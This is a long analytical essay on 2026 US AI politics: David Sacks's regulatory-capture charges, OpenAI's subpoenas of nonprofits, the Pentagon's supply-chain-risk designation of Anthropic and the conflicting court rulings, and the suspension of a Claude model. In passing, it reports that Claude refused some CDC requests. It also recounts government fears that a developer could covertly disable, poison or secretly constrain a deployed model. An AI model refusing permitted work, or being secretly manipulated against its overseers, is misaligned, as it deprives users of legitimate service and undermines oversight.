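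The fear of delay is reasonable, but Sacks overstated it. He said that drug and aviation regulators take years to approve a product, while Hassabis proposed a review of up to 30 days. In June Sacks had put America's lead over China at six to nine months. Delaying every American release by 30 days would shorten that lead by about one month in total, not one month per model, unless companies had to stop work on the next model while they waited. But a review might well take longer than promised, especially if the new body could not hire enough people who know how to test a frontier model.

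The alternative in the summer of 2026 was also worse than the queue Sacks described. Officials were already holding up releases, and companies did not know how to get approval. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former member of Trump's White House staff, argues that officials had no standard for judging a model safe, so they would refuse every request. It also argues that some officials were wrong to treat state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws address. A known test with a 30-day limit would probably have let companies release models sooner.

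Hassabis's plan does have two features that fit the capture charge. A start-up is exempt until its models reach the frontier, so it would come under the regulator just as it became a serious competitor. Hassabis also told Axios that being designated a frontier developer would be a "prestige kind of asset", and a large customer might well refuse to buy from a company without it. The board's independent majority helps guard against capture, but the regulator would still depend on a handful of companies for its budget while judging their products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that the body's effectiveness will depend on design choices like these.

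In September Sacks made the same charge against OpenAI, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Sacks told both men to "go ahead", saying their companies had a duopoly on the most advanced models and needed nobody's permission. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel". If they refused to slow down on their own, he wrote, people would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture".

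This is a good challenge, but it fits poorly with what Sacks had said in June. If China is only six to nine months behind and every month counts, two American companies cannot slow down for long without losing their lead, so they want rules that bind everyone. On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks over concerns about security and alignment. The delay was short, but by Sacks's own test it should have earned the company some goodwill. He replied that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious" and accused Anthropic's lobbyists of working against Amodei's stated principles.

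### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's suspicions grew out of a lawsuit. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and in 2025 was trying to become a more conventional company. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now owned a competitor, sued to stop the change. He also led a $97.4 billion bid for the company in February. OpenAI countersued, claiming he was harassing it, and began looking for people who might be helping him.

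On August 19, a man came to Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma with legal papers. Johnston was the only employee of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had published a critical report on OpenAI's history. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI wanted the names of all his donors, with dates and amounts, and every document he had about OpenAI's structure or any changes to it. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI whether Musk was funding him, and suggested this was unlikely because The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

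At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, a three-person group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice and then worked on SB 53. A sheriff's deputy served its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at home while he and his wife were having dinner. Calvin did not want to distract from SB 53, so he waited until Newsom had signed it before accusing OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

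The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a post hostile to OpenAI, reproduced all nine of the demands for documents that Calvin received. Six concern Musk, his suspected allies or the attempt to buy OpenAI, and whatever one thinks of their breadth, they have a visible connection to the lawsuit. The other three go well beyond it:

- the identity of every Encode donor, with the amount and date of each gift;
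- all documents about OpenAI's governance and any possible change to it;
- all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not they mention Musk.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this a routine step in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Kwon thought it strange for a safety group to side with Musk and wanted to know whether a competitor was paying for the work. He wrote that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, that deputies often serve papers as a second job, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Another OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

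OpenAI had reason to ask who funded the nonprofits it subpoenaed. Musk was trying to stop its restructuring, and in 2015 he had given $10 million to one of them, the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic later funded an advocacy group of its own. But OpenAI could have asked each nonprofit only about money from Musk, Meta or another competitor. It did not need Encode's correspondence with legislators about a whistleblower law to learn who funded the group, and handing over that correspondence could have exposed OpenAI employees who had talked to Encode in confidence.

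Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, also pointed out that Encode was not a party to the lawsuit. It had filed an amicus brief, which gives the court an outsider's view, and the brief already included information about Encode's funding. Three of the other recipients, including The Midas Project, had not filed one. Page wrote that the groups had in common their campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon confirmed this in a later post, but he thought that opposing the restructuring raised questions about whether a group was coordinating with Musk.

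Kwon also said that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. According to Calvin, one of those suggestions was to waive all the bill's requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. OpenAI tests its models with a federal body, as Kwon mentioned in the same post, so the waiver Calvin describes would have exempted it from the bill's requirements. Few supporters of SB 53 would have seen a difference between proposing such a waiver and opposing the bill.

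The court was sceptical of OpenAI's wider search for evidence. In August a judge said the court was reconsidering its decision to let the company investigate Musk's bid after "having seen the scope of the discovery" it was attempting. The court also blocked further demands for documents about the bid and any role Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The court was ruling on the scope of the search and did not find that OpenAI had tried to intimidate anyone. A private company's subpoena also cannot be First Amendment retaliation, because the amendment restrains only the government.

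The demands still burdened the nonprofits. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which saved it thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the demands would have a chilling effect and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the recipients' legal fees.

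Some of the sharpest criticism of the subpoenas came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that he was possibly risking his career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He warned against actions that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

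The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI had simply hired very aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is quite plausible, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's leaders set out to frighten anyone. But when the story broke, Kwon defended the demands rather than blaming the lawyers.

### Which rules would protect the largest companies

Sacks's charge depends on the idea that regulation costs small companies more relative to their revenue, which is often true. A hypothetical rule that costs every developer $5 million a year for lawyers, testing and record-keeping would take less than 0.01% of revenue at a company earning $65 billion, 1% at one earning $500 million, and half at a start-up earning $10 million.

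But a law like SB 53 would exempt that start-up from the main duties, which begin at $500 million. The worst case is a company that has just passed the threshold and pays the full 1%. That disadvantage would hardly keep a competitor out of a market in which a single training run can cost more than $100 million. The charge is therefore weak against disclosure rules with a threshold like this one. It would be much stronger if a legislature applied the same duties to every company, or lowered the threshold after the large companies had got used to the paperwork.

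Compulsory audits are a harder case because they cost more than publishing a plan and give the auditor access to a company's secrets. In a September post, Sacks claimed that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and would end up policing Anthropic's competitors. He offered no evidence in the post that METR had favoured anyone. But few people can do this work, and many of them have worked at one of the companies or have friends who do. A law could deal with much of this problem by requiring auditors to disclose such ties and step aside when they have one.

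The charge is strongest against rules that require approval before release, because delay hurts a new company more than an established one. An established company can keep selling its current model while it waits for a decision on the next. A new company with a single model has nothing to sell while it waits, and it keeps spending its investors' money. If officials also have wide discretion over what counts as safe, the company with the most lobbyists and former officials on its staff will find it easier to satisfy them. A revenue threshold protects a small start-up but not a well-funded newcomer, the competitor an incumbent would most like to delay. Fixed deadlines, published tests and a right of appeal would reduce the incumbent's advantage but not eliminate it.

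Sacks has more recently argued against approval on the grounds that it could lead to censorship. In November 2026 he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department and use it to make companies suppress "disinformation" and dissent, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). This objection is separate from capture, since a regulator that censors Anthropic's models is not working for Anthropic, and it is probably the better objection to a licence. Even a law that limited the regulator to dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks would carry the same risk of political pressure as the AI Kill Switch Act.

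An agreement among the leading companies to slow down comes closest to Sacks's description of a cartel. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers then pay more for less. If the agreement also bound trailing competitors, the leaders could keep their position with less effort. Whether it would be worth these drawbacks depends on how dangerous the next models are, which can't be judged from the companies' profits.

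Opponents of these rules, such as Sacks, Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, have commercial interests too, which doesn't make them or Anthropic wrong. Some people who want much stricter rules have no obvious stake in the companies. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in the autumn of 2026, called for public licensing of frontier AI. It also called for Anthropic to delay its public offering, which could raise more than $100 billion, until Congress had passed the licensing law.

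## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and two conflicting court rulings

Until February 2026, the Trump administration had mostly limited itself to arguing with Anthropic, as when Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture. After Anthropic refused that month to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, and it allows the government to exclude those products from contracts.

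A federal judge in California ruled in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which Hegseth had issued at the same time under a different statute.

### From contract to ultimatum

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traces the relationship to 2024, when American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

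Military users worked under a looser policy than the public did. It allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

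In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed each other draft contract language.

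Amodei defended the limit on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI allowed things that existing law "was not written to address". The Pentagon's clause did not answer that objection, because any use that Congress had never thought to forbid would count as lawful. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

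Both sides also argued in public. On January 9 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand did not single out Anthropic. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February discussed the subject with the New York Times.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency if it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national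 defence requires. On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### Two posts and two designations

Trump replied on social media at 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

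Taken literally, this applied to far more than weapons. In her first opinion in the case, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin gave the example of a defence contractor that used Claude for its customer service chatbot and would have had to give up either Claude or its defence contracts. She also noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

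Agencies responded quickly. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of the company's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of being associated with it.

The paperwork came after the announcement. On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

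Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic filed cases in two courts on March 9. The first law was section 3252 of title 10, a military procurement law from 2011, and Anthropic could challenge his use of it in an ordinary federal trial court. The second was section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that this act sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and gives the company 60 days to file.

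In the first rulings, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case.

### Lin's ruling on retaliation

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the response. If Anthropic did so, the government had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have.

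The government's lawyers argued that the dispute was a contract negotiation and involved no speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been arguing publicly about how far any government should use AI for surveillance and killing. The Supreme Court has held, in a case about public employees' unions, that bargaining can raise matters of great public concern. The government's lawyers did not dispute that measures this severe would deter others.

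Officials had put their motive, usually the hardest element to prove, in writing. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had also announced the punishment publicly before anyone made the findings the law required. Lin thought this made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

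She also relied on the fact that the two posts came the day after Amodei's statement. That timing is weaker evidence, because Hegseth had set the deadline two days before the statement.

The government answered that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. It argued that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon acted only when he rejected the contract term. Lin replied that both restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for classified work and praised Claude, and that nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also cited a filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and concluded that accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic from punishment.

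That last inference is the weakest step in her reasoning. Hegseth's ultimatum had offered that way out, and Michael was still trying to agree on terms on March 4. Anthropic could probably have prevented the designation by agreeing by Friday. But a supplier that refuses a buyer's terms normally loses only the contract, so the refusal alone does not explain the rest of the government's response. Michael's memorandum gives four reasons for the increased risk: Anthropic's contract terms, its alleged demand for a role in approving operations, its conduct in the press, and its questioning of one military use of Claude. Because the motives were mixed, the result depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof, which the law placed on the government.

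### When the government is the customer

Governments have more freedom to respond to speech when they act as employers. A public school may discipline a teacher for remarks that the state could not punish a private citizen for making. Courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in doing its work, a test named after the 1968 case *Pickering v. Board of Education*. The Supreme Court extended the test to government contractors in 1996.

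Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply because ordering other companies to stop trading with Anthropic is an exercise of state power, not a customer's decision to end a contract. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the test covers only making and ending contracts.

Lin applied the test anyway and reached the same result. The government's interest was national security, and its case for distrusting Anthropic rested partly on two incidents. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object. Lin found that nothing in the record,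 including these incidents, could justify measures that covered agencies with no security role and private deals unrelated to the military.

At the hearing, Lin also asked whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

An official's hostile remarks do not always prove retaliation. In another 2026 case, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, upheld a Trump order on federal employees' unions even though the talking points issued with it contained hostile language. The order itself had a legitimate security purpose and no retaliatory wording. Lin distinguished the case because Trump and Hegseth had put hostile language in the directives themselves.

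### A hearing that might have caught a mistake

Lin also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to follow a fair process before it takes away someone's rights. Damage to a reputation usually counts as such a loss only when the government also takes away a legal benefit, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. Lin relied on an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon listed it as a "Chinese military company".

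The case shows why a chance to respond is useful. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic could have told him that this was impossible, because a deployed Claude model doesn't change and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. But the company learned the reasons for its designation only after it sued. In a declaration to the court on March 17, Michael still said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. He dropped the claim a week later.

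The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" the next version of the software. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before installing it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Some risk remains, because testers can miss a fault they have no reason to look for, but that risk does not explain why the government could not wait a few weeks for Anthropic's reply.

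### Why section 3252 did not fit

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. An article in the national security law publication Lawfare calls these "espionage verbs" and says that Congress passed the law after a foreign intelligence service got into military networks through a USB drive. Lin likewise concluded that the law was about covert attacks, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. If stubborn bargaining made a company an adversary, the secretary could exclude any supplier he found difficult.

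Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress put in the law to prevent misuse. The law required him to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but he sent six identical notices without that explanation. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

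Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it did not believe its own account. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael had continued negotiating after calling the company an unacceptable threat. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had started using it.

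This is strong evidence against a fear of sabotage, since nobody would compel a suspected saboteur to supply the army's software. It is much weaker evidence against a fear that Anthropic was unreliable, because a buyer can badly need a product from a company it distrusts, and might well keep negotiating to get better guarantees. The distinction mattered a great deal in Washington but little under section 3252, which requires an adversary.

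Lin gave Anthropic most of what it wanted, but she rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and cleared several agencies that had taken no final action. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Lin said she would issue a permanent injunction, but the Pentagon remained free to end its contracts lawfully and buy its AI elsewhere.

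### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

When the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful, so the order was less than the "resounding victory" that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called it. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* made the same point from the right and called the label "plain old bullying".

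At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier model is a black box in this sense, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than its competitors. These concerns can justify singling out Anthropic only if the government has another reason to distrust it.

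The court ruled two to one for the government on September 25, in an opinion by Katsas. Anthropic had argued that section 4713, like section 3252, required malice. But section 4713, unlike section 3252, covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as "arrange, operate, or control", so the company's reasons for its conduct did not matter. Anthropic's later petition quotes this definition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

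On this reading, Hegseth needed only a reasonable basis for thinking that Anthropic could limit what Claude did in ways that endangered national security. He did not have to show that the company wished the military harm. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found that basis in Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them.

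The majority's reading of the text is reasonable but oddly broad, because every supplier arranges, operates or controls its own product in some way. In a list that begins with sabotage and malice, "otherwise manipulate" could also mean similar underhand acts. Without a requirement of bad intent, the main limit on the secretary's power is his own judgement of what national security needs, which judges rarely overrule.

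Anthropic's procedural complaints also failed. The majority treated any shortcomings as harmless because a chance to respond "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The majority may have been realistic about Hegseth, who had already announced that his decision was final, but its reasoning would mean that an official has less duty to hear objections the more firmly he has made up his mind in advance.

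The majority also rejected the claim that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its views. It held that the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow certain uses of its AI. This holding follows more easily from the majority's reading of section 4713 than from Lin's reading of section 3252, because if a supplier's restrictions are themselves the risk, the government has a reason to exclude the supplier regardless of what it said in public. Hegseth's post and Michael's complaint about the press are still evidence of another motive, and Anthropic says the majority ignored that evidence.

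Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", because that view would support the majority, and Anthropic cites her dissent in its own favour.

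### How far the rulings conflict

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Other measures under review | Trump's order to agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Retaliation claim | Accepted | Rejected |
| Due process claim | Accepted | Rejected |
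| Position in late November | Permanent injunction | Designation in force; rehearing request pending |

Both courts could be right about what the statutes mean. Congress used different words in 2011 and 2018, so a company can be a risk under one definition but not the other. The D.C. Circuit also never approved Trump's order to all agencies or Hegseth's ban on private business. Those were the most extreme measures, and Lin relied on them most when she found retaliation.

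The two rulings still conflict on the constitutional questions. The same secretary issued both designations on the same day because of the same dispute. If he issued one to punish speech, it's hard to see how his motive for the other could have been innocent. Lin and the majority also disagreed about whether a chance to reply might have changed the outcome. Neither court has to follow the other, so only a higher court can settle the matter.

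For businesses, the Washington ruling matters more for now because the government, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, "only had to win once". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the section 4713 designation as binding despite Anthropic's win in California. Contractors may have to certify that they do not use Claude in covered work, or remove it.

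On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That is difficult to accept when the computer industry's trade group complains that the decision leaves every contractor less certain of what counts as a risk (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

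By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small number of cases to base a forecast on.

The government had appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review reported after the September decision that nothing had happened in the California case since the permanent injunction.

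### The case for the Pentagon

The government's best argument, which has little to do with sabotage, is that an army has to know its equipment will do what its commanders lawfully order. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who sets bad limits on the use of force, but they can't remove Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, an America First Policy Institute statement, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to a supplier that becomes essential to the military and then keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

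Michael gave the example of a December 4 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits. Lin correctly read this as an offer of flexibility. But an officer with a minute to respond to incoming missiles would not have time to call Anthropic, and a rival power's officers would not have to make such a call.

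Trust also matters more with AI than with most equipment, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's values from its weights. Anthropic deliberately trains values into Claude. According to a Lawfare account of the California hearing, the government worried that the company might have built its limits into the model without disclosing them. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and Claude Gov had passed the Pentagon's tests. Still, a department planning to depend on a model for years would want more assurance than one successful round of testing.

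Ending Anthropic's own contract might not have been enough either, because other suppliers build Claude into the products they sell to the Pentagon. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules seem to provide ways to exclude a subcontractor.

These arguments justify demanding the clause and buying from another vendor when Anthropic refused it. They may also justify keeping Claude out of weapons systems, whoever sells them. They don't justify barring the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, which Lin had given as another example of the order's reach. The Lawfare article on section 3252 observed that the "government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor," and the Pentagon's ordinary powers would have dealt with most of the problem.

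The government's position is also stronger on surveillance than on weapons. If the law allows too much surveillance, Congress should change it, and it is odd for a software company to fill the gap in the meantime. But when Amodei declined to let Claude kill people without supervision, he was largely telling a customer that the product was not ready. A clause allowing all lawful uses would not have made Claude any better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. A military that depends on its suppliers needs to hear such warnings.

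### The coalition in court

Fifteen groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on April 22 as amici curiae, outsiders who advise a court on a case. Joel Thayer filed the only brief for the government, a day later. The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporters who seldom appear on the same side:

- civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression;
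- the libertarian Cato Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation;
- former secretaries of the armed services, former senior national security officials, and Leon Panetta, a former CIA director;
- 149 former judges, together with the Democracy Defenders Fund;
- trade associations, including CCIA, TechNet and the App Association;
- employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity;
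- Catholic theologians and ethicists;
- investors and the American Federation of Teachers;
- the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House.

Few of these groups are known mainly for campaigning for AI safety laws, and some had spent the previous year opposing them. CCIA, which wants Congress to override state AI laws, supported Anthropic in court because its members also sell to the government. In California, the trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment without any findings or process. The members also had to decide what to do with products that already contained work done with Claude.

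The civil liberties groups have long defended speech and opposed surveillance, which gave them reasons to help a company punished for criticising surveillance, whatever they thought of its other policies. The employees' interest was closer to safety. A group of 38 people who work in AI told Lin that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how the technology could go wrong.

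This coalition resembles the alliance that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws, since each member could oppose one government action without agreeing on anything else. It lasted into the autumn, when Panetta, former security officials and Catholic theologians again supported Anthropic in its request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). But their support for Anthropic doesn't mean they support testing or licensing AI models, because most of them would have filed much the same brief for a company that made encrypted phones.

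### A contract dispute or a backlash

The dispute began over contract terms rather than any request to Congress for legislation. Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its product in two ways when Hegseth gave it three days to sign. The company would probably have kept the contract if Amodei had accepted the clause, even if he had continued to campaign for state AI laws. OpenAI had supported New York's law on frontier developers, and it announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

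Amodei gave a different explanation in a February 27 message to employees, which later leaked to The Information. He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping to its red lines. He had a stake in the dispute and was writing at a difficult moment. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising how officials wanted to use AI, which is a narrower charge than punishing it for lobbying. She did not adopt Amodei's account of the motives.

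The contract dispute is not completely separate from the backlash against AI safety advocacy. The file that the Pentagon compiled to justify the designation includes Amodei's interview with the New York Times and his January essay, which is safety advocacy because it calls for firm limits on how governments use AI. Trump and Hegseth also brought up effective altruism and called Anthropic "woke", which had little to do with procurement and suggests that their objections went beyond the contract.

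The earlier campaign against Anthropic may have made the punishment harsher, even if it didn't start the dispute. Sacks and others had spent months portraying the company as an ideological enemy, which gave Trump and Hegseth a ready explanation for its refusal. Nothing in the court record shows that Sacks took part in the decision, or that Trump or Hegseth would have acted differently without those attacks.

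The exclusion gives other companies the same incentive whatever the motive for it was. A developer that doubts its model is safe for some military use now risks losing a sale if it refuses quietly, and risks much more if it explains its reasons in public. If the September ruling stands, the developer could be excluded merely for restricting how its model is used.

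## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the question of equal treatment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on June 9, 2026. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use it, although the administration had promised to leave AI developers alone. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the model off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic that March had mainly threatened the company's government business, but the June controls took a product away from ordinary customers.

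### The order Trump postponed

The administration's policy had started to change in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. Anthropic did not release it to the public. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the company's Glasswing programme gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, and later to about 40 more, so that they could repair their own software before hackers had similar tools. A commentary quoted in The Week's *AI* attributes the policy change to security agencies' alarm over Mythos, AI rules in other countries, and David Sacks's departure from his White House post in March.

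By May 7, Trump's team was close to adopting many of the Biden-era policies it had attacked (Fortune, 2026). It had drafted an executive order on reviewing new models before release. The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, then cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks had called Trump that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and give China the lead (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right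 had asked Trump for mandatory testing.

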